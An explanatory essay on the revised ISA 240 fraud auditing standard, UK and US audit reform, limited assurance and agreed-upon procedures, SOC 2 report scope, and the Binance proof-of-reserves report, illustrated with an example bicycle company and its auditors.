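The IAASB began collecting views on fraud in early 2020 and published its discussion paper on the expectation gap that year. It heard little from investors and other users of accounts, so after deciding in December 2021 to revise its fraud standard, *International Standard on Auditing 240* (ISA 240), it went back to ask them what auditors' reports should include about fraud. It published the draft in February 2024 and allowed 120 days for responses to its 12 questions. The IAASB staff's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) reports 89 responses from regulators, audit firms, professional bodies, investors and others.

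All 16 members approved the final text in March 2025. It applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so Pell & Croft will audit Tarn's 2026 accounts under the old standard and the 2027 accounts under the new one.

The old standard described auditors' duties and the inherent limitations of an audit in the same paragraph, so the duties always appeared alongside reasons an auditor might not meet them. The new standard puts auditors' duties before managers' duties and moves the limitations to a separate passage. It also states that the limitations do not reduce the duty to seek reasonable assurance against material fraud.

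Some respondents to the consultation feared that the new order would suggest that auditors, not managers, had the main responsibility for preventing fraud. Others wanted the standard to declare that auditors are not responsible for detecting fraud at all. The IAASB rejected this because auditors cannot seek reasonable assurance that accounts are free of material fraud without trying to detect it. Few respondents held this view, but it is striking that any did 36 years after SAS 53. They shared a misunderstanding that the profession attributes to the public.

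### Are the documents genuine?

The IAASB deleted a sentence from ISA 240 that allowed auditors to accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. Audit firms and professional bodies objected that the deletion might seem to widen auditors' duties. Regulators replied that the deletion did not go far enough, because the same sentence appears in ISA 200, the basic auditing standard.

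The regulators were right about its effect. With the sentence still in ISA 200, Pell & Croft may go on treating Tarn's delivery notes as genuine until something looks wrong. The IAASB says auditors need not design tests to find signs of forgery, although they may come across such signs in other work. If they do, they must investigate, as before. The FRC, the British regulator, reached the same conclusion when it adopted the text. Its *Feedback Statement and Impact Assessment* (2026) explains that auditors are as free as before to accept documents as genuine.

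The duty to investigate still does little to help auditors detect a good forgery, and the Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB), which supervises the IAASB, has pressed for a stronger duty. PIOB (2026) notes that several recent scandals involved auditors who failed to deal with falsified documents, and that people now expect an audit to include some work on this risk. In April it reported that the IAASB intended to replace the sentence in ISA 200 with an expectation that auditors do work on authenticity.

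That change belongs to a separate project on audit evidence, which the IAASB plans to finish in 2027. The IAASB published the project's drafts in August 2026 and asked for comments by 15 December (IAASB, 2026). If it makes the change as intended, the new wording could do more about forgery than anything in the revised ISA 240. How much more will depend on whether auditors must check with outside parties or only examine documents more closely.

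### Alertness and the final check

Auditors already had to use professional scepticism, meaning a questioning mind and a critical assessment of evidence. The new standard requires them to stay alert throughout the audit for signs of fraud and for fraud risk factors, which are circumstances that make fraud more likely. They must also design their tests without favouring evidence that supports the managers' figures.

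The old text required auditors to stay sceptical despite their past experience of managers' honesty. Some respondents wanted to keep the reference to past experience as a useful reminder, but the IAASB removed it because it preferred auditors to look at each year's audit with "a fresh pair of eyes". Pell & Croft may have found Tarn's finance director truthful for six years, but the new standard does not prompt them to consider that in the seventh.

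Before finishing the audit, auditors must do what the IAASB calls a stand-back, asking whether their assessment of the fraud risks still holds and whether they have enough evidence to respond to those risks. The draft left this out because other standards contain similar checks, and the IAASB added it after some respondents objected. Small oddities can look harmless one at a time. A customer who is slow to confirm a balance, a delivery note with an unfamiliar reference and a burst of sales in the last week of December might each have an innocent explanation, and three different juniors at Pell & Croft might have accepted them. A partner who considers all three together is more likely to notice the invented orders, provided that the juniors wrote the oddities down.

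### Whistleblowers and small frauds

Tips expose far more fraud than auditors do, at least in ACFE's cases. The draft only advised auditors to learn about a company's whistleblower programme, but the final standard requires them to do so if the company has one. Some respondents had worried that a requirement would lead auditors to treat the lack of a programme as a fault in every company, however small.

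The standard also counts an allegation as suspected fraud, and auditors must find out enough about each one to judge it. Respondents pointed out that a large company may receive hundreds of complaints, many of them groundless. The IAASB therefore let auditors drop any matter that is "clearly inconsequential" once they have understood it. It refused to limit the duty to frauds with a material effect, since auditors cannot know the effect before they have looked into the matter.

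Under the revised ISA 240, auditors can drop a fraud only if it is clearly inconsequential. Suppose an employee writes to Tarn's hotline that the storeman is stealing gears. Pell & Croft can drop the matter if they learn that he took one set of brake pads, but probably not if he took £30,000 worth of gears, even though that is well below their £200,000 threshold. In that case, the partner in charge must decide whether the theft affects the rest of the audit, and the firm must tell Tarn's board or audit committee. The old ISA 240 required the firm to tell them about a theft by someone in the storeman's position only if it made the accounts materially wrong, although a separate standard on breaches of the law already used the "clearly inconsequential" test. In the UK, the FRC adds that a fraud does not meet this test if there is any doubt about whether it is clearly inconsequential.

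None of this requires Pell & Croft to look for the storeman, so a shareholder who wants auditors to catch thieves will be better off only if somebody else notices the storeman first.

### Fraud in the auditor's report

Auditors of listed companies already describe key audit matters. Under the new standard, they must consider which of these relate to fraud and give each a subheading that makes the connection clear. The accompanying guidance encourages them to include at least one. According to the IAASB's summary, matters related to fraud are ordinarily among the most significant in an audit because users of accounts have said they care about these matters.

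Tarn's 2027 audit report could contain a useful passage of this kind, explaining that the sales team's bonuses depended on December sales, so the auditors wrote to 40 customers to confirm their orders. It could also contain a paragraph saying that managers everywhere can override controls, which Pell & Croft could paste into every report they sign. Some auditors in the Netherlands, where rules already require them to write about fraud, have used such standard text. The IAASB responded that auditors can make the passages specific, and deleted a sentence that might have implied that sales and management override must always appear.

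The draft had gone further, requiring auditors to say so if they had no key audit matters related to fraud. Respondents warned that readers might take this statement for more than reasonable assurance, and the IAASB agreed that it could widen the expectation gap. Auditors might also have invented a bland key audit matter to avoid making the statement. The requirement would also have fitted badly with the rules that let auditors leave out a key audit matter in certain circumstances.

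"We have no key audit matters related to fraud to report" would mean that Pell & Croft gave other subjects more attention that year. But many shareholders would read it as "we found no fraud", and some as "there is no fraud". The halo effect that Hatherly, Innes and Brown found makes such misreadings plausible.

The IAASB will require auditors who find no material uncertainty about going concern to say so, though it chose not to require a similar statement when there are no key audit matters related to fraud. The difference is defensible because auditors do reach a conclusion on whether a material uncertainty exists. A statement that there were no fraud-related key audit matters would report only how auditors had ranked the matters in the audit, and readers could mistake it for a finding that there was no fraud.

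Omitting fraud from an auditor's report can also mislead. If Tarn's report has a passage on fraud for five years and none in the sixth, an attentive shareholder may conclude that the risk has gone. The IAASB has reduced this problem by making such omissions rare, though this adds standard text to reports.

### Why auditors need not be suspicious

Some respondents wanted auditors to adopt a "suspicious mindset". The IAASB rejected this, along with stronger verbs such as "challenge" and "question", because it wanted to keep the audit distinct from a forensic audit. Forensic investigators look into a particular suspicion and may follow a single payment through every document and bank account it touched. They have time for this because they do not also have to form an opinion on a whole set of accounts by a reporting deadline.

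A general attitude of suspicion would be expensive if auditors took it seriously, because Pell & Croft would have to confirm with outsiders most of what Tarn told them, even though Tarn's managers are probably honest. The case for suspicion is stronger if auditors apply it selectively. The fraud rate that Dyck and colleagues estimate is high enough to justify real suspicion about the figures that managers have most reason to inflate. The presumption about sales already works this way, and extending such presumptions would cost less than making auditors suspicious in general.

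The IAASB also rejected requests from some respondents to put more emphasis on the limits of auditors' powers, such as being unable to seize documents or interrogate people. It replied that readers generally understand these limits already, and that a longer list would obscure auditors' duty.

### New duties or old ones restated

The *Basis for Conclusions* says that auditors' responsibilities "remain unchanged", in response to the complaint that the new order of paragraphs shifted responsibility from managers to auditors. Julie Corden, who chaired the group that drafted the standard, called it "a practical and meaningful shift" in how auditors assess and respond to fraud risks, according to IAASB (2025). Both descriptions are fair, because the objective is the same but the work towards it has grown in some areas.

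| Change | What it adds to Pell & Croft's work on Tarn |
|---|---|
| Duties described before limitations | Nothing |
| Sentence on genuine documents deleted | Nothing, as long as ISA 200 keeps it |
| Alertness throughout the audit | Little for a firm that was already sceptical |
| Whistleblower programme | They must learn how Tarn handles reports of fraud |
| Suspected fraud | They must understand each case, and tell the board or audit committee unless it is clearly inconsequential |
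| Stand-back | They must reconsider the fraud risks and evidence before finishing |
| Key audit matters | They will probably have to write about fraud in the report |

The revision does not change Pell & Croft's duty regarding the invented orders. Missing them through carelessness was a breach under the old standard and will be one under the new. The revision does make such a breach easier to prove, because a regulator can see from the file whether the auditors asked about the hotline and what they wrote at the stand-back. A general duty to be sceptical leaves little such evidence. But Michael Power's criticism of auditing applies here, because a file can record every required step and still show little about whether anyone thought hard.

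Restating a duty can narrow the gap if auditors have been doing less than it requires. It does little to close the gap for the 35% of people in ACCA's survey who expected auditors to always detect any fraud, because the new standard still limits the duty to material misstatement.

### Britain's longer list of proposals

Britain had considered much bigger changes. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, the government asked Sir Donald Brydon, a former chairman of the London Stock Exchange Group, to review what audits are for. In his December 2019 report, Brydon argued that the fraud standard left auditors' duty unclear and should say that they must try to detect material fraud in all reasonable ways. He also wanted auditors to be suspicious, to train in forensic accounting, and to learn from a public register of fraud cases kept by the regulator.

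He also proposed that directors publish a statement of what they had done to prevent and detect material fraud, and that auditors report on whether the statement was appropriate. Under this proposal, a shareholder could have compared Tarn's account of its controls over sales with Pell & Croft's view of them.

The proposals about auditors got furthest. In 2021 the FRC revised its version of ISA 240 to make auditors' duty on fraud clearer. ICAEW's *Proposed revisions to ISA (UK) 240 and ISA (UK) 570* (2026) points out that this revision went beyond the international standard of the time. In 2023 the government laid regulations that would have required the directors' statement from companies with at least 750 employees and £750 million of turnover, but it withdrew them that October. Tarn would have been exempt.

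A planned audit reform bill remained. ICAEW's *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill* lists the bill's main aims as a new regulator with stronger powers, stricter rules for a wider class of companies, and a way to hold directors to account for their existing reporting duties. The FRC can currently discipline only those directors who are accountants.

The government dropped the plan on 19 January 2026 without publishing a draft. McDougall (2026), in *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair*, gave three reasons: some of the reforms would raise costs for business, audits and their regulation had improved since Carillion, and Parliament was short of time. The minister conceded that the reforms "would be beneficial" and still intends to give the FRC a proper legal basis when time allows.

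Liam Byrne, the recipient of the letter and chair of the House of Commons business committee, said that calling reform less pressing would not make corporate wrongdoing vanish and would make it less likely to be spotted, according to Board Agenda's *Ditching audit reform risks UK reputation* (2026). The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the minister's justifications "specious" and warned that the FRC's progress could slip once politicians lost interest. ICAEW was also disappointed, although it agreed that audits had greatly improved. That improvement is a reasonable argument for leaving auditors alone but a weaker one for leaving directors alone, because better audits do not give the regulator any power over a director who signs false accounts.

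The FRC published the revised ISA (UK) 240 on 30 April 2026, with the same effective date as the international standard. It had received only 19 responses to its consultation, eight from audit firms. Several respondents repeated the worry that auditors would add a fraud-related key audit matter by default, and the FRC promised to watch for this. It kept a few British additions, including a duty to discuss with the board the fraud risks particular to the company's industry. British auditors must also explain in their report how far they thought the audit could detect irregularities, including fraud. FRC (2026) expects "minimal additional work" beyond what the international standards require, since most of the stricter rules were already British practice.

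### Two American timetables

The AICPA approved its new fraud standard, SAS 151, in the summer of 2026, after more than three years of work. Like the international text, it requires auditors to understand a whistleblower programme if there is one, and it has more detailed rules on responding to suspected fraud. The AICPA's *New Auditing Standard Clarifies and Enhances CPAs’ Responsibilities Relating to Fraud* (2026) says that auditors' overall objective is the same and that managers and boards remain primarily responsible. The standard covers periods ending on or after 15 December 2028, so it first applies to the 2028 accounts of a company with Tarn's calendar, a year after the international standard does.

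The AICPA also kept its own definition of fraud, which Journal of Accountancy's *A&A Focus recap* describes as narrower than the international one. The American definition covers deception that makes the accounts wrong, while the international one covers deception to gain any unjust or illegal advantage, whether or not it affects the accounts.

Listed companies will wait longer for a new fraud standard. The PCAOB had fraud on its agenda before new leaders took over. In May 2026 those leaders dropped almost all earlier projects, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026). In June they asked the public which projects to take on, and the list of candidates included fraud (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*). The regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was among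 those who urged the PCAOB to focus on fraud risks.

By November fraud was back among the PCAOB's current projects. Its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* page says that staff will consider aligning *AS 2401* with the revised ISA 240 and with SAS 151. Staff were still evaluating comments and developing a project plan, and the page gives no date for a proposal. For now, auditors of the largest American companies work under a fraud standard that dates in substance from 2002, while auditors of small private companies will have a newer and stricter one starting with the 2028 accounts.

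### Cost, liability and the managers' duty

Audit firms make the cost argument mostly on behalf of small firms. The Texas accountants' society, TXCPA (2025), generally supported the AICPA's proposal but questioned how smaller practitioners would apply it. British respondents worried about references to forensic experts, whom a small firm may be unable to find or afford, and the FRC replied that the references are guidance, not a requirement. The "clearly inconsequential" threshold is another concession to cost. These answers are sensible, but if British auditors have almost nothing extra to do, there is no reason to think they will find much more fraud.

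The argument about liability is less often stated openly. When a company collapses, the people suing its auditors compare the audit with the standards, and Accountancy Today expects the revised British standards to feature in negligence cases. The new text would help a lawyer for Tarn's bank because it puts the duty first, says that the limitations do not reduce it, and lists steps that Pell & Croft either did or did not take. The risk of being sued helps to explain why audit firms wanted to keep the sentence on genuine documents, which is useful to an auditor who has believed a forged letter. The firms also had a legitimate reason, since auditors cannot work if they must prove the origin of every document.

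Fear of liability can make audits better or merely more defensive. An auditor who expects to be sued may call more of the client's customers, or may write longer memos and more cautious paragraphs about fraud. Standards that set out clear steps at least protect a firm that followed them, because the firm can show the court what it did before a clever forgery deceived it.

Almost everyone in these consultations agreed that managers and boards have the primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud, a principle that would also have fit the storeman's case. Managers and boards are there all year, design the controls, and can dismiss employees who steal. If shareholders relied mainly on auditors, directors might make less effort to prevent and detect fraud.

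It fails when the managers are the ones committing fraud, which is when shareholders most need someone else to catch it. Tarn's board could still catch the sales director, but managers choose much of what the board sees. Brydon proposed making directors state publicly what they had done about fraud, so that others could hold them to it. Part of this survives in other British rules. Since September 2025, a large company has been criminally liable if an employee commits fraud for its benefit and the company had no reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. This could cover invented orders that flatter the company's results, but not stolen gears, because the company is the victim of that theft. Since January 2026, the UK Corporate Governance Code has also asked boards to describe how they reviewed their internal controls. Neither rule requires a statement on fraud, so Tarn's 2027 annual report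 will probably include a passage on fraud from its auditors but not from its directors.

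## How limited assurance and agreed-upon procedures work, and how readers take them

The new fraud standards apply to audits, but companies also publish figures outside their accounts and can choose how thoroughly to have them checked. Suppose Tarn reports that it caused 2,300 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions in 2027, from the gas its factory burned, the fuel in its vans and the electricity it bought. Tarn's managers do not realise that their spreadsheet omits a second gas meter, for the paint ovens, which accounts for another 400 tonnes. Pell & Croft judge that an error of more than about 115 tonnes, or 5%, would matter to readers, so the omission is material.

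### One figure, checked three ways

Pell & Croft could give reasonable or limited assurance on the figure, or carry out agreed-upon procedures. For either kind of assurance, they would follow the IAASB's *General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), known as ISSA 5000, which covers periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. For most other subjects outside the accounts, practitioners use the general assurance standard, ISAE 3000, which appears in Malaysia as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). Agreed-upon procedures have a separate standard, the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), or ISRS 4400.

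| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Agreed-upon procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Pell & Croft do | Consider each way the figure could be wrong, including a missing source. Compare the meters on site with the gas supplier's records, test many bills and recalculate the total. | Ask staff how they compile the figure. Compare it with last year's figure and with the number of bicycles made, and check a few bills. | Compare 24 monthly gas and electricity bills with the spreadsheet, because Tarn asked for that. |
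| What they write | In our opinion, Tarn prepared the figure, in all material respects, in accordance with the reporting rules. | Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Tarn did not prepare the figure, in all material respects, in accordance with the reporting rules. | 23 bills agreed with the spreadsheet. The March electricity bill was 1,800 kilowatt-hours higher. |
| Would they find the second meter? | Very probably | Perhaps | Only by accident |

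The first two columns differ partly in how the practitioners assess risk. For reasonable assurance, Pell & Croft must separately assess each claim the emissions figure implies, such as that it is complete and that it is accurate. Assessing completeness leads them to look for missing meters. For limited assurance, they need only assess how likely the figure as a whole is to be wrong, so they might not ask specifically about meters.

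### "Nothing came to our attention"

A limited assurance conclusion is worded negatively and reports the result of a search, so its value depends on how that search was done. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), practitioners identify where the information is likely to be wrong and carry out procedures that respond to those risks. They can stop there unless something makes them think that the information may be materially wrong. In that case, they must do what the guide calls a "deep dive", collecting evidence until they can conclude that a material misstatement is unlikely or establish that there is one.

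If Tarn's missing meter was in last year's figure and somebody dropped it by mistake, emissions per bicycle will fall sharply and Pell & Croft will have to find out why. If Tarn has left it out every year, the comparison with last year will look normal, and Pell & Croft could truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention.

The practitioner's skill also matters. In one of the IAASB guide's examples, a food company's managers attribute a fall in emissions to lower production during a lockdown. A member of the assurance team reasons that people probably bought more tinned food in a lockdown, and the sales records show that they did. A less alert colleague would have accepted the managers' explanation and found nothing to follow up.

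Limited assurance has no minimum number of procedures, but it must be "meaningful", which the IAASB defines as likely to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". It can range from that level to just below reasonable assurance. Practitioners judge where in this range their work should fall, and the report ends with the same standard sentence wherever it falls.

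A calculation shows how much that sentence can conceal. Suppose that one emissions figure in five is materially wrong before anyone checks it, and that practitioners never give a clean conclusion on an error they have found. The chance that a figure with a clean conclusion is still wrong depends on how often their work would have caught the error:

| Chance of catching a material error | Chance that the figure is wrong despite a clean conclusion |
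|---|---|
| No check at all | 20% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 95% | 1% |

Nobody knows how often limited assurance catches errors in practice. But the two middle rows could both plausibly describe limited assurance, and a shareholder who saw only the conclusions could not tell them apart.

Hasan, Roebuck and Simnett (2003), in *An investigation of alternative report formats for communicating moderate levels of assurance*, found that practitioners around the world used four main forms of report for work of this kind. Some gave an opinion on the procedures they had carried out, some gave negative assurance, and others gave a positive conclusion, with or without a paragraph on its limitations. A positive conclusion is easier to read than negative assurance, which at least sounds different from an audit opinion.

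### Agreed-upon procedures

An agreed-upon procedures report gives no conclusion. Under ISRS 4400, the client must acknowledge that the procedures suit its purpose, and the practitioner makes no representation that they do. The findings must be facts that a second firm would be expected to reproduce by following the same steps. The IAASB gives the example of listing every contract worth more than $25,000 and checking whether at least three approved contractors bid for each.

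The standard discourages language that could make agreed-upon procedures sound like assurance. It warns practitioners about phrases such as "we certify" and "we verify", and about words such as "material", which readers may interpret differently. Even "review" is risky, because some readers will take it to mean a limited assurance engagement. Every report must also disclose that the practitioner might have reported other matters if it had performed more procedures.

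Tarn's bank could learn from such a report exactly what Pell & Croft did, which is more than it learns from most audit reports, but it must decide for itself whether matching 24 bills is enough. The second gas meter has no line in the spreadsheet and its bills were not among those Tarn chose, so even a careful and honest report would not mention it. The agreement does not require Pell & Croft to look for the meter, though if they noticed it at the factory, they would have to judge what to do.

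Clients can exploit their power to choose the procedures. Practitioners must refuse the work if they know the procedures are inappropriate for its purpose, for instance because someone chose them to bias the reader's decision, but they may not know. The international ethics code also does not require independence for this work, although the report must disclose whether any independence rules apply. The IAASB notes that people may assume independence when the practitioner is also the company's auditor, as Pell & Croft are.

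### Scope, and the example of a SOC 2 report

A report can be based on thorough work and still cover very little. Tarn's figure of 2,300 tonnes excludes the smelting of its aluminium, which happens at other companies' plants and may produce several times the emissions of Tarn's own operations. Pell & Croft could therefore give reasonable assurance on the figure without examining most of the emissions from making a bicycle.

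Many reports select their subject in this way. The lift maker Schindler published a limited assurance report on its "Selected Indicators 2024", which include its greenhouse gas statement. A model report from XRB, New Zealand's accounting standard-setter, gives reasonable assurance on some emissions, limited assurance on others and none on the rest of the company's climate statements. The IAASB allows such mixtures but stresses that readers need to understand which level of assurance applies to which information.

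A SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on a service provider's controls, illustrates most of the ways scope can narrow. Suppose Tarn runs its online shop on servers rented from Marlow Cloud, an invented hosting company. Tarn's IT manager asks for evidence that Marlow is secure, and Marlow sends its SOC 2 report. The report gives an opinion with reasonable assurance, so the work is comparable in depth to an audit, but the IT manager still has several things to check.

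He should first check which criteria the examination covered. The AICPA's criteria for SOC 2 cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is always included, and the service company chooses whether to add the others. If Marlow chose only security, the accountant has not examined Marlow's controls against the availability criteria, which are the ones relevant to whether the shop will stay online in the week before Christmas.

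Marlow's managers also write the description of the system that the accountant examines. The description might cover the main hosting platform but omit a newer database service that Tarn also uses. If Marlow rents space in another company's data centre, the report can exclude the data centre's controls. The report usually also lists controls that customers must operate themselves, such as cancelling the passwords of staff who leave. If Tarn doesn't operate them, Marlow's controls may not protect it.

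The dates a report covers also matter. A Type 1 report covers, as of a single date, the design of the controls and whether the company had put them in place. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. If Marlow had a good rule for approving new user accounts on 30 June but ignored it for the rest of the year, a Type 1 report would not reveal this. A Type 2 report covering January to June 2027 is out of date by November. Service companies often fill the gap with a letter from their own managers saying that nothing important has changed, but no accountant has checked that letter.

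Finally, the IT manager should read the accountant's tests and their results. An accountant might find that Marlow failed to approve two of the 25 new accounts in a sample, list both as exceptions, and still give a clean opinion if other controls made up for them. If the failures were serious enough, the accountant would qualify the opinion, but Marlow would still "have a SOC 2" and could still display a badge on its website. The report is an accountant's opinion, not a certificate, although people often call companies "SOC 2 certified".

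Accountants restrict SOC 2 reports to readers who understand the service, such as customers and their auditors. According to Forvis Mazars' *The new agreed upon procedure standard* (2022), practitioners can now choose whether to restrict agreed-upon procedures reports too. One reason the IAASB gives for a restriction is the risk that outsiders will misunderstand the work. This makes sense for the detailed report, but it means Tarn's customers cannot read the exclusions and exceptions in Marlow's report and know only that the report exists.

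### Can readers tell the levels apart?

The experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, Low and Boo (2012) gave participants either a limited or a reasonable assurance report. Some versions included "contrasting statements" comparing the amount of evidence and the level of assurance with those of the other kind of report. Participants could not distinguish the two levels without these statements, which improved their understanding.

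Current limited assurance reports include a comparison with reasonable assurance. The model text in the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) includes a warning that the practitioner did less work and that the assurance is "substantially lower". The model report for reasonable assurance has no matching comparison with limited assurance.

In *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments*, Janvrin, Dilla and colleagues (2017) showed non-professional investors a company's financial and sustainability results, with an assurance report on the sustainability information that was either separate from or combined with the report on the accounts. Participants mistakenly thought that limited assurance conveyed more assurance than reasonable assurance. When the reports were separate, they also judged the company a better investment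 if its sustainability assurance was limited. The level of assurance made no difference to their investment judgements when the reports were combined, but they found the combined reports harder to understand and the sustainability information in them less credible.

The wording may explain why people ranked the levels the wrong way round, though the study does not establish this. In everyday English, "reasonable" can mean merely acceptable, and few people would guess that reasonable assurance is the highest level offered. "Nothing has come to our attention" sounds like an all-clear, whereas "in our opinion" sounds like a personal view.

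Other studies found that people ranked the levels correctly. Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009) reported in the *Australian Accounting Review* that readers had more confidence in sustainability reports with reasonable assurance from a large accountancy firm. In *Managing Expectations* (2025), Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues compared MBA students, standing in for non-professional investors, with experienced auditors. The students distinguished limited from reasonable assurance whether the company had written its sustainability report mainly for investors or for a wider public, but they lowered their confidence for limited assurance by less than the auditors did.

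*Does level of CPA firm assurance affect investing decisions?* (2019) supports the same conclusion for accounts rather than sustainability reports. It compared accounts that no accountant had worked on with accounts that had been compiled, reviewed or audited, and investors saw less risk at each step. The lower risk they saw in reviews and audits fits the assurance those provide, but in a compilation the accountant only helps to put the figures together and gives no assurance. Investors seem to have taken some comfort from the accountant's presence alone.

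These results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments tested different things. Ranking two levels of assurance correctly is easier than knowing how far apart they are, so a reader may manage only the ranking. The wording of the reports also varied. If contrasting statements matter as much as Low and Boo found, participants should show better understanding in studies whose reports included them. Janvrin and colleagues' result is the hardest to reconcile with the others, and it would be unwise to conclude from it that most investors rank the levels backwards.

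Most of these experiments probably make the reader's task harder by showing each participant only one kind of report. Low and Boo did this, as did Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues (2023) in *The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level*, which tested 436 American non-professional investors. Someone who sees only a limited assurance report has to know already that a higher level exists. A shareholder reading Tarn's annual report is in the same position, so the experiments are realistic on this point.

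The comparison with auditors in *Managing Expectations* is useful because auditors know how little work a limited engagement can involve. Limited assurance covers such a wide range that even they cannot say exactly how much less confidence is right, so a reader who knows only the level of assurance cannot judge this accurately. The summary of work in a limited assurance report is more informative, but most readers skip that kind of text. The IAASB tells practitioners not to embellish the summary or imply that they obtained reasonable assurance.

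### The case for limited assurance

Limited assurance can still be a good product, because it costs less and a company with a fixed budget can use it to have more subjects checked. Suppose Tarn can pay for 400 hours of work. Pell & Croft could spend them all on reasonable assurance for its emissions figure, or spend 100 hours each on limited assurance for emissions, water use, factory accidents and waste. If each figure has a 20% chance of being materially wrong, and reasonable assurance would catch 95% of errors, the first plan catches 0.19 errors on average. If limited assurance catches only half of them, the second plan catches 0.40. The second plan catches more errors on average as long as limited assurance catches more than about 24% of those present.

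This calculation treats all four figures as equally important. If the bank has agreed to cut the interest rate on Tarn's loan when emissions fall, the emissions figure deserves the deeper check. The errors that limited assurance misses may also be the worst ones, because a manager who falsifies a figure can make it look plausible beside last year's.

Practitioners already check a wide range of subjects. In 2021, 320 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, voluntarily bought assurance on some of their sustainability information (CFA Institute, 2024). The IFAC's *Deep Dive Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2023) found that accountancy firms generally covered three or four sustainability topics, while other providers tended to specialise in narrower work, especially on greenhouse gases. If regulators had demanded reasonable assurance from the start, many of these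 companies might have bought none.

Limited assurance can also be a step towards reasonable assurance. Accountants have spent more than a century developing the records and controls behind financial accounts, but Tarn's emissions figure may come from one employee's spreadsheet. An early limited engagement would probably uncover missing bills and undocumented assumptions, which Tarn could fix before paying for a deeper check. The IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) reports that most jurisdictions that require assurance, or are moving towards requiring it, are starting with limited assurance and plan to change to reasonable assurance later. Australia is phasing in both levels for climate reports, according to AUASB (2025).

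Reasonable assurance does not always follow limited assurance. The European Union originally planned to begin with limited assurance and consider reasonable assurance later, but in February 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the later stage. The IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* refers only to limited assurance when describing the standards the Commission is now developing. Reducing the burden on companies is a legitimate aim, but European readers may keep receiving limited assurance for many years while thinking of it as close to an audit.

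Companies have little reason to buy reasonable assurance voluntarily if investors do not distinguish it from limited assurance. Suppose reasonable assurance on emissions would cost Tarn £60,000 and limited assurance £20,000, and shareholders are almost as reassured by the cheaper report. Tarn's finance director would need some other reason to spend the extra £40,000. If shareholders reacted as Janvrin and colleagues' participants did, the more expensive report might even make Tarn look worse.

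## Cases in which a narrow check was taken as a guarantee

The participants in those experiments misjudged invented companies and lost nothing by it. In three real cases, someone wrote a report on what they had checked, and others repeated the result in fewer words. Customers, buyers or patients who had never seen the report took the short version as a guarantee and acted on it.

Trust in a narrow check can turn out to be misplaced because the checkers looked at too little, because they did their work badly, or because others made the report sound broader than it was. Bad work also creates false assurance, but the limited scope does not cause it, and a clearer statement of the scope would not have prevented it.

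### Binance's bitcoin

The crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 after using its customers' deposits to support an affiliated trading firm. Customers of other exchanges wanted to know whether their own coins were still there. Changpeng Zhao, who ran Binance, the largest exchange, promoted proof of reserves as an answer, and Fortune (2022) reported that he told a conference in Indonesia it would be essential.

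Proof of reserves compares the coins an exchange controls with the coins it owes its customers. Anyone can look up how much bitcoin an address holds on the blockchain, the public ledger of every transaction. It is harder to verify that the exchange controls the address and that its list of debts is complete.

Binance hired the South African branch of Mazars, an international accounting firm, to carry out agreed-upon procedures, which give no assurance. Mazars' *Binance POR Report* (2022) lists ten, and the main ones were these:

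1. Binance supplied a list of addresses, and Mazars looked up the balance of each at the last second of 22 November 2022.
2. To test who controlled an address, Mazars could tell Binance to move a set amount from it at a set time. For the wallets that Binance used for everyday withdrawals on two of the blockchains, Mazars only checked that public tracking websites had labelled them as Binance's. Those websites add labels on request, after a review that does not test who holds the key.
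3. Binance extracted its debts to customers from its own database. Mazars inspected the scripts, relying on managers to explain the settings, watched them run, and checked the number of rows and the total.
4. Mazars combined the customers' balances into a Merkle tree. A program turns each record into a short code, then combines the codes step by step until one is left. Customers can use that final code to check that their own balance is in the total, but a missing balance comes to light only if its owner looks.

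The work covered bitcoin and two tokens that represent bitcoin on other blockchains. It did not cover whether Binance held enough of any other coin, what the company owed lenders, or its internal controls.

Binance owed its customers 597,602 bitcoin and held 582,486, or 97%. It had lent about 21,860 bitcoin to customers who had pledged other crypto assets as security. Leaving out those loans reduces the debt to 575,742 bitcoin and raises the ratio to 101%. The higher figure is fair if the security is good. Mazars described the loans as more than covered, but the only check it reported was obtaining Binance's own list of loans and security, and it gave no totals. If the pledged coins lost value much faster than bitcoin, Binance could be left with a real shortfall.

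Mazars wrote that its work was "not an assurance engagement", that it expressed no opinion, that it made no representation about whether the procedures were appropriate, and that no independence requirements applied. But some of the overselling began in the report itself, where Mazars said it meant to offer customers "additional transparency and reassurance" and described some addresses as "verified", the kind of word that the standard on agreed-upon procedures discourages.

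Zhao announced the Mazars report on Binance's bitcoin reserves on Twitter on 7 December with the words "Audited proof of reserves. Transparency." The Block's *Binance's bitcoin reserves are collateralized 101% according to Mazars report* (2022) reported that Mazars had "concluded" that the reserves were fully collateralised. Thomas (2022), in *Binance Proof-of-Reserves Audit Shows Holdings Are Overcollateralized*, went further, saying that Binance had enough assets for mass withdrawals, although Mazars had looked only at bitcoin. The Cryptonomist (2022) called the reserves "fully guaranteed" in its headline.

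Reporters could have avoided treating Mazars' check of Binance's reserves as an audit. Bloomberg Tax's *Binance Seeks to Reassure Crypto World With Proof of Reserves* quoted the sentence in which Mazars declined to give an opinion, and Blockworks' *Binance Shows ‘Proof’ It Has All Your Bitcoin* included critics' views. Two months later, Fortune's *Binance says full audit of balance sheet to be delayed* (2023) still called Mazars' work an audit, even though the article was about Binance not having had a full audit.

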